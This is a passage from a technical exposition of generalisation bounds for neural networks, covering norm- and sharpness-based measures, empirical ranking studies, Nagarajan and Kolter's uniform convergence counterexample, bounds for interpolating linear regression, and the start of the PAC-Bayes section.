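Counting only the functions that training can find, instead of all those the architecture can express, does not help here, because stochastic gradient descent itself found the networks that fit random labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) discuss this distinction between a network's effective and nominal capacity in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*.

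However, a class restricted by norms or margins may still be small. For example, linear predictors with weights of length at most M and inputs of length at most 1 have a Rademacher complexity of at most M/√n on n examples. If such a class could fit almost any random signs with margin 1, its complexity would be about 1 or more, so M would have to be at least about √n, or 224 for 50,000 examples. The subclass with M = 10 has a complexity of at most 0.045, so it cannot do this. If it contains a predictor that fits the true labels with margin 1, the margin bound guarantees that predictor an error rate of at most about 9% plus a small confidence term, even though the larger class can fit any labels.

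Zhang and colleagues allow for this by saying that their reasoning applies to the VC dimension "unless we further restrict the network". They doubt that the existing norm-based bounds explain their results. In their experiments, weight decay, which favours small norms, stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels but did not stop Inception. Bartlett and colleagues found smaller normalised margins for random labels than for true ones, which suggests that norms and margins carry some information about generalisation.

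Suppose label noise makes even the best possible classifier err on a share q of new examples. A network that fits every training label then has a generalisation gap of at least q, however large the sample size n, so no valid bound on the gap can tend to zero for such networks. If the complexity term is a norm divided by γ√n, the ratio of the norm to the margin γ must therefore grow at least in proportion to √n. Such bounds need not be vacuous in the sense used here, since a bound of 15% when q is 10% would be informative, although Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that they would be vacuous.

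### Size, ranking and cause

A small bound is useful as a guarantee. To compare networks, we need a measure that ranks them correctly by their generalisation gap, and to explain generalisation, we need one that identifies what makes the gap large or small. A measure can meet one of these needs without meeting the others. For example, multiplying the true gap by a million gives a vacuous bound that ranks networks perfectly, while a bound of 30% for every network in a collection may be correct and informative but does not rank them.

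Even if a measure ranks networks correctly by their generalisation gap, it may not cause the gap. Deeper networks might have smaller norms but generalise better for unrelated reasons. The norms would then predict the gap, but reducing them at a fixed depth would not shrink it. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues point out in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) that proving a bound helps to establish a causal link between a measure and the error. But if the bound is vacuous, the proof gives little information about the errors that networks actually make, so they turned to experiments.

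### Ranking 2,187 networks

Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings: batch size (the number of examples per training step), dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the optimiser. Three choices for each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total to more than 10,000. The researchers tested over 40 measures, some taken from bounds and others suggested by experience.

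Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01. Otherwise some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the generalisation gap. They discarded the networks that did not reach this loss, which were fewer than 5% of the total.

For each measure, they checked every pair of networks to see whether the one with the larger value also had the larger generalisation gap. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for a random one and −1 for a reversed one.

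A measure can score well on τ by capturing a single setting. In these experiments, a measure that captured only depth and was otherwise random would have τ = 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore computed τ separately for each group of three networks that differed in only one setting, averaged the results for each setting, and then averaged over the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this final average, called Ψ.

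| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm measure | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Frobenius distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes measure (random changes to the weights) | 0.293 | 0.360 |
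| Sharpness bound (worst-case changes) | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus random noise of 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

A network is sharp if small changes to its weights are enough to raise the training error substantially. The study measured sharpness by finding the largest change that kept this error at or below 10%, using either random changes or the most harmful ones. The version with random changes comes from PAC-Bayes bounds, which a later section explains.

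The spectral-norm measure did worst. Among networks that differed only in depth, its ranking was almost exactly reversed, with an average τ of −0.908. Deeper networks usually had smaller generalisation gaps, but the measure grew with depth. Higher dropout usually reduced the gap too, while increasing the spectral measure and the distance from the initial weights. These failures do not contradict the theorem, since a bound can grow while the gap shrinks as long as the bound stays above the gap. However, they show that the bound's error is not just a constant factor.

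The spectral bound improves when training moves the weights less, but in this collection the networks that had moved further from initialisation tended to generalise better. This was also true among networks trained without weight decay. The path norm, by contrast, was positively correlated with the generalisation gap for all seven settings, as a complexity measure should be.

The last row of the table gives an idea of how high a score can be. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points to the true gap reduces Ψ to 0.487, because networks that differ in one setting often have similar gaps. The best sharpness measure scored slightly higher. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) interprets the lower scores of the measures that combine sharpness with weight norms, 0.360 and 0.398, as a sign of limited explanatory power.

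Jiang and colleagues also tried to get closer to causes by testing how much information a measure gives about which of two networks has the larger gap when up to two of the settings are already known. The same sharpness measure came first again. The spectral measure did better than the path norm because this test ignores direction, so a measure that reliably ranks networks in reverse still scores well. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were relatively small, all convolutional, and trained only to classify images.

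### Averages and worst cases

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to the averaging, arguing that a theory of generalisation should hold in every setting it is meant to cover. They therefore score each measure by its worst result. They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs.

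Each test compares two configurations that differ in a single respect: learning rate, depth, width, training set size or dataset. Training each configuration with ten random seeds gives 100 pairs of networks. The sign-error is the share of these pairs in which the measure wrongly predicts which network has the larger generalisation gap, with more weight on pairs whose gaps differ more. The tests exclude comparisons in which the difference was within the noise. A measure's robust sign-error is its largest sign-error over the remaining comparisons.

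All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 100%, meaning that for each measure, at least one change of configuration led to the wrong prediction for every pair of seeds. The average error can be low despite such a failure. A measure that is always right in 99 comparisons and always wrong in one has an average error of 1% but a robust error of 100%.

The worst-case score can never improve as comparisons are added, and it shows that a measure fails but not how often. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also examined each kind of change separately. Most measures were good at predicting the effect of a larger training set, though some norm-based ones increased with more data in certain small networks. The effect of changing depth was hard to predict with any measure, and some PAC-Bayes measures did best. The effect of changing width was difficult to test because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed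 a difference in the gap larger than the noise.

The scoring rule only partly explains why the two studies disagree. Most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout, whereas none of Dziugaite and colleagues' did, and only the later study filtered out noisy comparisons. Even on average, no measure in the later study predicted the effect of depth on CIFAR-10 much better than chance, although Jiang and colleagues had found several that did well. Norm-based measures best predicted the effect of the learning rate in the later study, but sharpness was far better in the earlier one. The ranking of the measures thus depends on which networks are in the collection. In both studies, the path norm did fairly well on average and spectral measures did poorly.

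### New tests since 2025

The path norm looks less reliable when Zhang and Louis re-examine it in *Position* (2025). They trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on up to 50,000 small images of clothing, and computed a version of the path norm that squares the weights. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the optimiser Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and did not consistently rise or fall. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error barely differed between the three setups. In Jiang and colleagues' data, too, the path norm was almost uninformative about changes in the learning rate, with an average τ of only 0.049.

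The PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to these choices, but it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, although the test errors were clearly different. The parameter count varied least between optimisers and learning rates, because it does not depend on the training procedure. A stable measure need not predict generalisation well, since in Jiang and colleagues' comparison the parameter count was negatively correlated with the generalisation gap.

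Papers continue to report new sharpness measures that correlate better with generalisation. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that its measure ranked networks better than other sharpness measures on several tasks, including CIFAR-10 with the convolutional network ResNet-18. But the measure has an adjustable parameter, and the published comparison uses the value that gave the highest correlation, which favours the new measure. Its advantage therefore needs to be confirmed on networks that were not used to choose the parameter.

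Evidence on transformers is thinner. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on a collection of Wikipedia text. With AdamW, a common optimiser for transformers, the usual sharpness measures had a strongly negative correlation with the gap. The paper's own measure tracked the gap better. At high learning rates, training may keep moving over a set of weights instead of settling at one point. The measure estimates the dimension of this set from how strongly a training step stretches or shrinks small differences between weights in each direction. Tuci and colleagues also prove a bound on the largest gap anywhere in the set.

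Sakai and Imaizumi could not check whether their bounds rank trained transformers correctly, because the BERT models were published without the training losses needed to calculate their generalisation gaps.

### Changing the norms directly

We can test for a causal link between a norm and test error by changing the norm while keeping everything else fixed. Dziugaite and colleagues discuss the simplest case, a linear classifier. Doubling its weights changes none of its predictions but doubles any bound proportional to the norm of the weights alone. They regard the norm here as a result of the data and the training method, one that can be a proxy for other properties as long as nobody changes it directly. Dividing the norm by the margin removes this dependence on scale, as we saw for linear predictors.

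This division may not be enough in networks with normalisation layers. These layers rescale the network's internal signals, so multiplying all the weights by a constant can leave the outputs, and hence the margins, unchanged. Zhang and Louis prove that two training runs of such a network can compute the same function at every step while the weights grow exponentially in only one of them. In that run, a measure based on raw weights grows without limit, although the test error is the same in both. To avoid such effects, Jiang and colleagues merge the normalisation layers into the neighbouring weights before computing any measure.

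Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, instead changed the norms during training. They asked how far one can restrict the hypothesis class in advance without increasing the test error. To study this, they proved two bounds on the Rademacher complexity of networks with convolutions and skip connections, both by covering the network layer by layer. One bound depends mainly on norms, while the other depends mainly on the number of parameters, with the norms inside a logarithm.

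They trained a ResNet-18 without normalisation layers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories. They limited how much each layer could stretch differences between inputs and how far its weights could be from their initial values. Every 15 training steps, they moved the weights back towards the permitted range. The table compares unrestricted training with the tightest limits that did not increase the test error.

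| Dataset | Norm-based bound | Parameter-based bound | Test error | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ → 1.8 × 10⁸ | 880 → 780 | 24% → 21% | 0% → 6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ → 2.6 × 10⁸ | 930 → 790 | 54% → 52% | 0% → 36% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4.5 × 10¹³ → 8.9 × 10⁸ | 1,100 → 890 | 62% → 62% | 0% → 41% |

The limits reduced the norm-based bound by a factor of about 56 for CIFAR-10 and about 50,000 for Tiny ImageNet. Unrestricted training therefore produces much larger norms than good test performance requires. With the limits, networks needed similar norms on all three datasets, although Tiny ImageNet is much harder than CIFAR-10.

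All the values are vacuous. The parameter-based bound is at least 200,000 times smaller than the norm-based bound in every case, but it fell by only 11 to 19% while the generalisation gap fell by 38 to 70%. Graf and colleagues therefore consider the norm-based bound the more useful measure of capacity.

The experiment is only limited evidence that norms play a causal role. The gap shrank mainly because the restricted networks fitted the training data less well, while their test errors hardly changed. Graf and colleagues also chose the limits using the test data, which is reasonable for finding out what is possible but makes the test errors look slightly better than they are. Jiang and colleagues note that ordinary training may already favour some kinds of simplicity, and that nobody can switch this tendency off to get a clean comparison in any such experiment.

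### When a tight bound explains little

Even a bound close to the true error may not explain why a network generalises. Zhang and Louis examined bounds that Lotfi and co-authors obtained by compressing a network and adding a complexity penalty to the compressed network's training error. As the training set grew, this training error rose towards the compressed network's test error, while the complexity measure in the penalty hardly changed on either CIFAR-10 or MNIST. The bounds were tight largely because the compressed networks made many errors on the training data. They do not explain why the original networks, which can fit those data almost perfectly, still generalise.

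This does not weaken the guarantee for the compressed network. A held-out test set has the same limitation in a more extreme form. It estimates the error accurately, but Dziugaite and colleagues call it "essentially silent" as a theory of generalisation.

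## A classifier that generalises although uniform convergence fails

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed a linear classifier with almost zero test error for which the two-sided uniform deviation stays close to 1, even when the class contains only functions that training is likely to return. Restricting the class in this way therefore does not always fix a vacuous uniform convergence bound. The result does not cover one-sided bounds, and researchers later found ways around it for some linear models.

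### Bounds that grow with the training set

More training data should lower a generalisation bound, ideally as fast as it lowers the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter checked this on MNIST, using networks with five layers of width 1,024. They trained each network by stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of 1 until it classified 99% of the training examples with a margin of at least 10. Using the same margin each time makes networks trained on different amounts of data comparable.

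The test error fell as n^(−0.43). Nagarajan and Kolter then evaluated the spectral-norm bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and a closely related norm-based bound by Neyshabur and co-authors, omitting constants and logarithms from both. Both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data cuts the test error by a factor of 3.3 and raises the bounds by a factor of at least 6.6.

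Both bounds have √n in the denominator, so their numerators must have grown at least as fast as n^1.18. The product of the spectral norms alone grew in proportion to n, and the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. Measuring distance from a point other than the initial weights would not have helped much, because networks trained from the same initial weights on two independent training sets also ended up further apart as n increased.

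The bounds did not grow with n in every setting. With a batch size of 32, they fell as n^(−0.23), although the test error fell faster, as n^(−0.44). For 16,384 examples, increasing the batch size lowered the bounds by a factor of about 100 but slightly raised the test error, so the bounds ranked the batch sizes in the wrong order. The growth also depended on the architecture. At width 128 and batch size 1, the bounds grew as n^0.94, whereas for a single hidden layer of 50,000 units they were almost flat. The bounds did not fall as fast as the test error in any of these settings.

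Nagarajan and Kolter ruled out a simpler explanation for the growth of the bounds, that a network's scores have large bumps around the training points that leave the predicted classes unchanged. Such bumps would make training margins much larger than test margins, and a bound derived from the scores by contraction would have to be at least as large as that difference divided by γ. But the difference between the average margins fell as n^(−0.33) while the bounds grew. They then examined uniform convergence itself.

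### The smallest possible class

Write f_S for the function that training returns on the sample S. Choose a set T of typical samples with total probability at least 1 − δ, and let the class contain only the functions f_S for S in T. Now take the largest value of

|R(f) − R̂(f)|

over all functions f in this class and all samples in T on which R̂ may be computed. The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound is the smallest value that any choice of T can give.

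A smaller class would leave out functions that training returns on typical samples, and the bound would no longer apply to them. The definition also assumes exact knowledge of the data distribution and the training algorithm, which a user never has. If this bound is close to 1, every two-sided uniform convergence bound is also close to 1.

The function and the sample vary separately in this definition, so if a function is trained on one typical sample, its empirical risk on every other typical sample must also be close to its population risk.

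### One signal and many noise coordinates

In the example, each input has a signal part s with a few coordinates and a noise part v with d coordinates, where d is much larger than n. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is s = 2yu for a fixed vector u of length 1/√n, so it determines the label. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance 32/d, so the squared length of v is about 32. The noise carries no information about the label.

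All weights start at zero. For each training example, the algorithm takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase the margin y f(x), which adds yᵢxᵢ to the weights. At the end, the signal weights are 2nu, which points in the right direction, and the noise weights are Σᵢ yᵢvᵢ, the sum of all the noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

On a new example, the margin is

y f(x) = 4 + y ⟨Σᵢ yᵢvᵢ, v⟩.

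The new noise vector is independent of the stored ones, so the second term has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 32√(n/d). For n = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000 this is about 1. The margin is then almost always positive, and the error rate is about 0.004%.

The stored sum includes each training example's own noise vector, which adds ‖vᵢ‖² ≈ 32 to that example's margin. Training margins are therefore about 36, and the training error is zero.

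Let S′ be the training sample S with the sign of every noise vector reversed and the signals and labels unchanged. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is exactly as likely as S. On S′, each example's own noise vector counts against the correct label, so the classifier trained on S has a margin of about 4 − 32 = −28 and gets every example wrong.

T may omit a fraction δ of all samples, but this is not enough to exclude every bad sample, because T has to be the same for every function and each function has its own bad sample. Draw S at random. The probability that S lies outside T is at most δ, and the same holds for S′ because it has the same distribution. The probability that f_S has population risk above ε is also at most δ, and the probability that f_S classifies any example in S′ correctly is at most 2δ/3. These probabilities add up to less than 1 when δ ≤ 1/4, so for some S none of the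 four events occurs. For this S, the function f_S belongs to the class and S′ belongs to T. The population risk of f_S is at most ε and its empirical risk on S′ is 1, so they differ by at least 1 − ε.

This is Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem, in which the generalisation gap is at most ε while the tightest two-sided bound is at least 1 − ε. It requires d to be at least a constant times each of n ln(n/δ) and n ln(1/ε). For n = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the published constants require about 13 million noise coordinates, but by the direct calculation above, one million is enough. Even with a margin loss, no choice of γ gives a guarantee below 50%.

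The margin bound for linear predictors has the same problem. The weight vector has length 6√n, the inputs have length 5.7 and the margins are about 36. The growth of the weights therefore cancels the √n in the denominator of the complexity term 2BM/(γ√n), which is about 1.9 for every n. The theorem shows that no other description of the set of likely weight vectors would give a much better two-sided bound.

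In this example, the number of noise coordinates has to grow with n, so each sample size has its own distribution. In a second example, an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and fixed hidden weights, the number of coordinates needs to grow only as fast as ln n. Neither example uses explicit regularisation in training. Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work with regularisation such as weight decay.

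### Two spheres and a trained ReLU network

The linear example separates signal from noise by design. To test a network trained in the usual way, Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes on concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units on 4,000 to 65,000 points. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.5), where n is the number of training points.

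Here they built the bad sample by moving every training point straight to the other sphere and switching its label. Because the points are uniform on both spheres, this sample again has the same distribution as the original. The trained network misclassified every point in it, even with about 65,000 points. They established this by experiment, and the rest of the proof is the same as before.

A moved point is only 0.1 from a training point of the opposite class, whereas two random points are about 1.4 or 1.5 apart. Plots of the decision boundary show it bending around the training points far enough to misclassify the nearest points on the other sphere, but typical test points are far from these bends.

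The result depends on the spheres being close together. With an outer radius of 2, the network made no errors on the test data or the moved points, so the argument fails. The argument also weakens if the training set becomes too large relative to the network's width or the input dimension.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale and complicated on a very small one. The MNIST measurements are consistent with this but do not test it directly, because they concern only two bounds. A bound that uses a better norm might not grow with n, and this would not contradict the theorem, since nobody has shown that a bad sample exists for the MNIST networks.

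Even so, in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) regard the result as a strong argument that no method based on uniform convergence is likely to explain generalisation. They turn to algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained model changes when one training example is replaced. In his thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) leaves open both modifying uniform convergence and developing entirely new tools.

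### One-sided and two-sided deviations

To guarantee a low test error, we only need to know that R(f) is not much larger than R̂(f). The proof above uses the opposite case, a function with low population risk and high empirical risk on S′. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, call this "not a particularly concerning failure mode". Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, similarly argue that the example shows uniform convergence may fail to prove that an algorithm has poor accuracy, whereas the goal is to prove good accuracy.

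This objection is correct, and Nagarajan and Kolter state the limitation themselves. In their example, a one-sided bound holds trivially. If we choose T so that every function in the class has a risk of at most ε, then R(f) − R̂(f) is at most ε for every function and every sample. But this argument is circular, because we have to know that the functions have low risk before we can choose the class.

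The standard methods cannot give a useful one-sided bound here because their proofs also bound the other side. Symmetrisation bounds the expected supremum of R(f) − R̂(f) by 2 Rad(G), where G is the class of losses. Exchanging the roles of the two samples gives the same bound for R̂(f) − R(f). In the linear example, for almost every sample S, the function trained on S′ is in the class and gets all of S wrong. The expected supremum of R̂(f) − R(f) is therefore close to 1, so 2 Rad(G) must be at least about 1, and the one-sided guarantee in the standard theorem is vacuous. Using covering numbers to bound the Rademacher complexity does not avoid the problem.

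Nagarajan and Kolter extend the argument to PAC-Bayes bounds (explained in the next section) that apply to a single network instead of a random one. For one common type, they show that the bound must be at least about 0.22 in the linear example. A bound of 0.22 would be far above the true error but not vacuous.

### Replacing the classifier with a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a different predictor. Let q be a surrogate that resembles the trained function f but depends less on the details of the sample. Then

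E[R(f) − R̂(f)] = E[R(f) − R(q)] + E[R(q) − R̂(q)] + E[R̂(q) − R̂(f)].

We need uniform convergence only for the middle term, over the class of possible surrogates. The other two terms compare f with q, and we can bound them by any available method.

For Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, the natural surrogate sets the noise weights to zero. This surrogate has a margin of 4 on every example and makes no errors, so the last two terms vanish. The first term therefore contains the entire gap of 0.004%, and we know its size only from the Gaussian calculation. The decomposition is valid, but uniform convergence contributes almost nothing to the estimate of the gap.

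Negrea and colleagues study a related classifier for which the middle term matters more. The inputs are random b-bit strings, labelled by a fixed rule. The trained classifier is right everywhere except on the complements of the training inputs, which are the same strings with every bit flipped. Its error rate is at most n/2^b. However, replacing every training input by its complement gives an equally likely sample, and the same classifier gets nearly all of that sample wrong. The two-sided uniform deviation is therefore again close to 1.

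The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training input and predicts by averaging over classifiers trained with random values in their place. It has the same expected population risk as the original classifier, but its error rate on the complemented sample is about 2^(−k) instead of about 1. For b = 60 and n = 10,000, the resulting bound on the expected generalisation gap is 0.10 for k = 20 and 0.00009 for k = 30.

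The surrogate must retain enough information about the sample. If it retained none, the surrogate class would contain a single averaged classifier, and the decomposition would only restate the original gap. Negrea and colleagues also acknowledge that the low risk of their classifier is easy to prove directly.

The other example is linear regression with more coordinates than training examples. Many weight vectors then fit even noisy labels exactly. The standard choice is the shortest, the minimum-norm interpolator, which gradient descent finds when started from zero. If the labels contain noise of variance σ², no predictor can have a risk below σ². For suitable input distributions, the risk of the minimum-norm interpolator approaches σ² even though it fits all the noise. This is known as benign overfitting.

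The surrogate is the minimum-norm interpolator of the same inputs with noise-free labels. Its generalisation gap tends to zero uniformly over the surrogate class. The first term also tends to zero, but the proof comes from an earlier direct analysis by Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler. The last term tends to σ² because the surrogate does not fit the noise in the training labels. The sum is therefore σ², as expected for a predictor with zero training error and a risk of σ².

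Negrea and colleagues originally claimed the result under weaker conditions on the inputs, but Alexander Tsigler found an error, and the corrected version needs the same conditions as the earlier analysis. In both of their examples, the proof uses an exactly specified data distribution. They do not construct a surrogate for a trained deep network.

### Restricting the class to interpolating predictors

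Zhou and colleagues change the class instead of the predictor. They use the same kind of regression, with a fixed number of signal coordinates of variance 1 and a very large number of junk coordinates whose variances add up to λ. As the number of junk coordinates grows, the minimum-norm interpolator behaves more like ridge regression on the signal alone, which is least squares with a penalty of λ on the squared weights. The interpolator's risk tends to σ² if λ/n tends to zero.

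Ordinary uniform convergence fails here because the smallest ball of weight vectors that contains the minimum-norm interpolator also contains vectors whose empirical and population risks differ by an amount that grows without limit. Restricting the class to likely outputs of the algorithm helps, but the two-sided deviation is still at least 3σ². To see why, suppose there are no signal coordinates, so the labels are pure noise. Reversing the sign of every input gives an equally likely sample. The interpolator trained on that sample predicts −yᵢ on the original input with label yᵢ, so its average squared error on the original sample is about 4σ². Its population risk is σ², so the two risks differ by about 3σ².

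In this comparison, the interpolator has a large error on the sample used to test it. Zhou and colleagues therefore take the supremum only over predictors with zero training error on the given sample. This makes the bound one-sided, because R(w) − R̂(w) is then R(w). Learning theory has long used this restriction for problems without noise. Zhou and colleagues show that in their setting a small norm and zero training error are together sufficient for good generalisation, though neither is sufficient alone.

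Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to general linear regression with Gaussian inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every weight vector w of length at most M with zero training error satisfies

R(w) ≤ (1 + τ) M² E‖x‖² / n,

provided that M is at least the length of the true weight vector. The term τ is at most a constant times (ln(1/δ)/n)^(1/4). Apart from this term, the right-hand side is the square of BM/√n, the complexity bound for linear predictors, with the mean squared input length in place of B².

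The leading constant has to be 1 for the bound to show that the interpolator is close to optimal. In the junk-coordinate example, the minimum-norm interpolator has a squared length of about σ²n/E‖x‖² when λ grows more slowly than n, so the bound tends to σ². A leading factor of 2 would double that limit. The bound also covers interpolators somewhat longer than the minimum, rising by 21% if the weight vector is 10% longer. Koehler and colleagues regard this as evidence that the small norm is what matters, rather than some other property of the minimum-norm solution.

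Their general theorem allows any closed and bounded set of weight vectors in place of the ball. It measures the set by its Gaussian width, the expected largest inner product, in absolute value, between a vector in the set and a random Gaussian vector. This leads to new results for interpolators that minimise the sum of absolute weights. The proof allows the inputs to have a few strong directions, as long as the number of these directions is small compared with n. The remaining directions must be weak and numerous, so that the noise can spread over them without harming predictions much.

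Even with no strong directions, the factor in front of the general bound may be as large as 2 at 10,000 examples and 1.1 at a million, for δ = 0.1, so guaranteeing a factor close to 1 requires a large sample. The proof depends heavily on Gaussian inputs, although Koehler and colleagues know of no reason why a similar bound should not hold more widely. For linear regression, uniform convergence over a suitable class can explain why an interpolator generalises, but the theorem does not cover networks that learn their own features.

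### Bounds computed from the trained predictor alone

The bound of Koehler and colleagues uses the distribution of the inputs, whereas Bartlett and Long consider bounds that do not. These bounds limit the excess risk R(h) − R*, where h is the minimum-norm interpolator and R* is the lowest achievable risk, and they may depend only on h, the sample size n and the failure probability δ. Each bound must hold for every distribution in which the inputs and labels are jointly sub-Gaussian with parameter 1. Increasing n by a factor of up to two, with h unchanged, must also raise the bound by at most a constant factor.

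Under these assumptions, there are distributions with Gaussian inputs for which the true excess risk is at most c/√n with high probability, while the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least one half. This happens for most values of n, and the share of such values grows as δ shrinks. The result holds however the bound is proved, even if the proof does not use uniform convergence.

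The proof compares two situations. In one, the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution, so no input occurs twice, and the interpolator generalises well. In the other, all data come from a finite list of inputs, a constant times n of them, drawn beforehand from the same Gaussian. A training sample then contains a substantial share of all possible inputs. At each input that occurs once in the sample, the interpolator reproduces a single noisy label, so it predicts future labels there less well than the best predictor does. Its excess risk is therefore at least a constant.

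The interpolator depends only on the distinct inputs and the average label at each. After this averaging, a sample from the finite list has the same distribution as a Gaussian sample of suitable random size with slightly different label noise. The trained predictor therefore has the same distribution in both cases. A valid bound must be large for the finite list, so it must often be large in the Gaussian case too.

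Koehler and colleagues explain why Bartlett and Long's result does not contradict their theorem. The bounds that Bartlett and Long rule out cannot use the training error or the noise level, whereas a bound for interpolators uses the fact that the training error is zero. The two results also bound different quantities, one the excess risk and the other the generalisation gap. Finally, a theorem restricted to Gaussian inputs does not have to hold for the finite list that forces the other bounds up.

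### No bound is tight for every algorithm and distribution

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) allow the bound to use the whole training sample as well as the trained function. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true risk for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. They study uniform tightness by asking whether any formula can estimate the error rate from the sample and the trained function.

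Take a hypothesis class with VC dimension k and a sample of size n ≤ k/2. Consider only distributions for which some function in the class makes no errors. Even then, no formula can come within

(k − n)/(4k)

of the true error rate for all algorithms and distributions, with a failure probability much below one half. Both limits hold up to terms that vanish as k grows. For n = k/2 the accuracy limit is 1/8.

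The proof uses k points that the class can label in every possible way, with inputs drawn uniformly from them and the true labelling picked at random. One algorithm happens to return the true labelling and makes no errors. Another returns a random labelling that fits the sample of n points. It is wrong on about half of the unseen points, so its error rate is at least about (k − n)/(2k). In both cases the formula receives a random sample and a random labelling that fits it, so its output has the same distribution. Its best possible estimate is therefore halfway between the two error rates.

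Ordinary networks are large enough for this theorem to apply. The construction by Zhang and colleagues in the previous section gives a network with 202,352 weights that can assign any labels to 100,000 small colour images. Its VC dimension is therefore at least 100,000, so the theorem covers training sets of up to 50,000 images.

Gastpar and colleagues argue that the theorem covers Rademacher, spectral-norm, Frobenius-norm and path-norm bounds when applied to large networks, though they say that other researchers may reasonably disagree. They offer it as a partial explanation of why the measures Jiang and colleagues tested were not tight. But the theorem does not prove that any particular bound is loose for a particular network and dataset. The hard cases include labels with no relation to the images, and a bound could be loose on those but still accurate on real photographs.

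A bound may also depend on the training algorithm, as the tightest bound of Nagarajan and Kolter does. Gastpar and colleagues prove a trade-off for such bounds. Suppose the sample is too small for any algorithm to succeed on most distributions in some collection. If an algorithm nevertheless learns one part of the collection well, and samples from that part often look like samples from the rest, no formula can estimate the algorithm's error accurately across the whole collection.

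In the main example, the inputs are lists of d numbers from 0 to 10, and the label is a weighted sum of these numbers, modulo 11. Any two different functions of this kind agree on exactly one eleventh of all inputs, so a learned function has an error rate of either 0 or 10/11. The algorithm returns a function from a certain subspace whenever one fits the data. It succeeds if the true function lies in that subspace. If the true function lies outside, some function in the subspace will often fit the sample by coincidence, and the algorithm returns the wrong one. When the sample size n is less than d, every formula for estimating the error rate is off by at least 0.45 with a probability above 40%, averaged over the possible functions. For comparison, choosing between 0 and 10/11 by coin toss would fail 50% of the time.

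With two labels instead of eleven, these functions are parities, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. The limits then weaken to an error of at least 0.25 with a probability of at least 14%. Neural networks can represent parities, and some specially designed networks can learn a suitable subset of them by stochastic gradient descent, so the trade-off applies to at least some networks.

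Neither theorem applies to estimates from a held-out test set, because the set provides new examples. For bounds without held-out data, Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating either the distributions for which the bound should be tight or a property of the algorithm that rules out the hard cases. Koehler and colleagues do the first by assuming Gaussian inputs in their theorem.

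## Non-vacuous bounds for large models: a prior in place of a cover

Uniform convergence bounds apply one penalty to every function in a class. If we fix a probability distribution over the class, called the prior, before seeing the data, we can instead give each function its own penalty, which is smaller for functions with higher prior probability. When training returns a function with enough prior probability, the bound can be informative even if the class as a whole could memorise any labels. One such bound guarantees that a compressed version of LLaMA2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, has a loss of at most 4.28 bits per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 14.97 bits for random guessing. But most of these guarantees apply to an altered copy of the model, and a few thousand held-out examples usually give a tighter guarantee.

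### The PAC-Bayes inequality

Let P be the prior and let Q, the posterior, be any distribution over the class. Q may depend on the data. If each prediction uses a new function drawn from Q, the expected risk is E_Q R(f). An ordinary trained network corresponds to a posterior that puts all its probability on one function.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q is from P:

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q ln( Q(f) / P(f) ).

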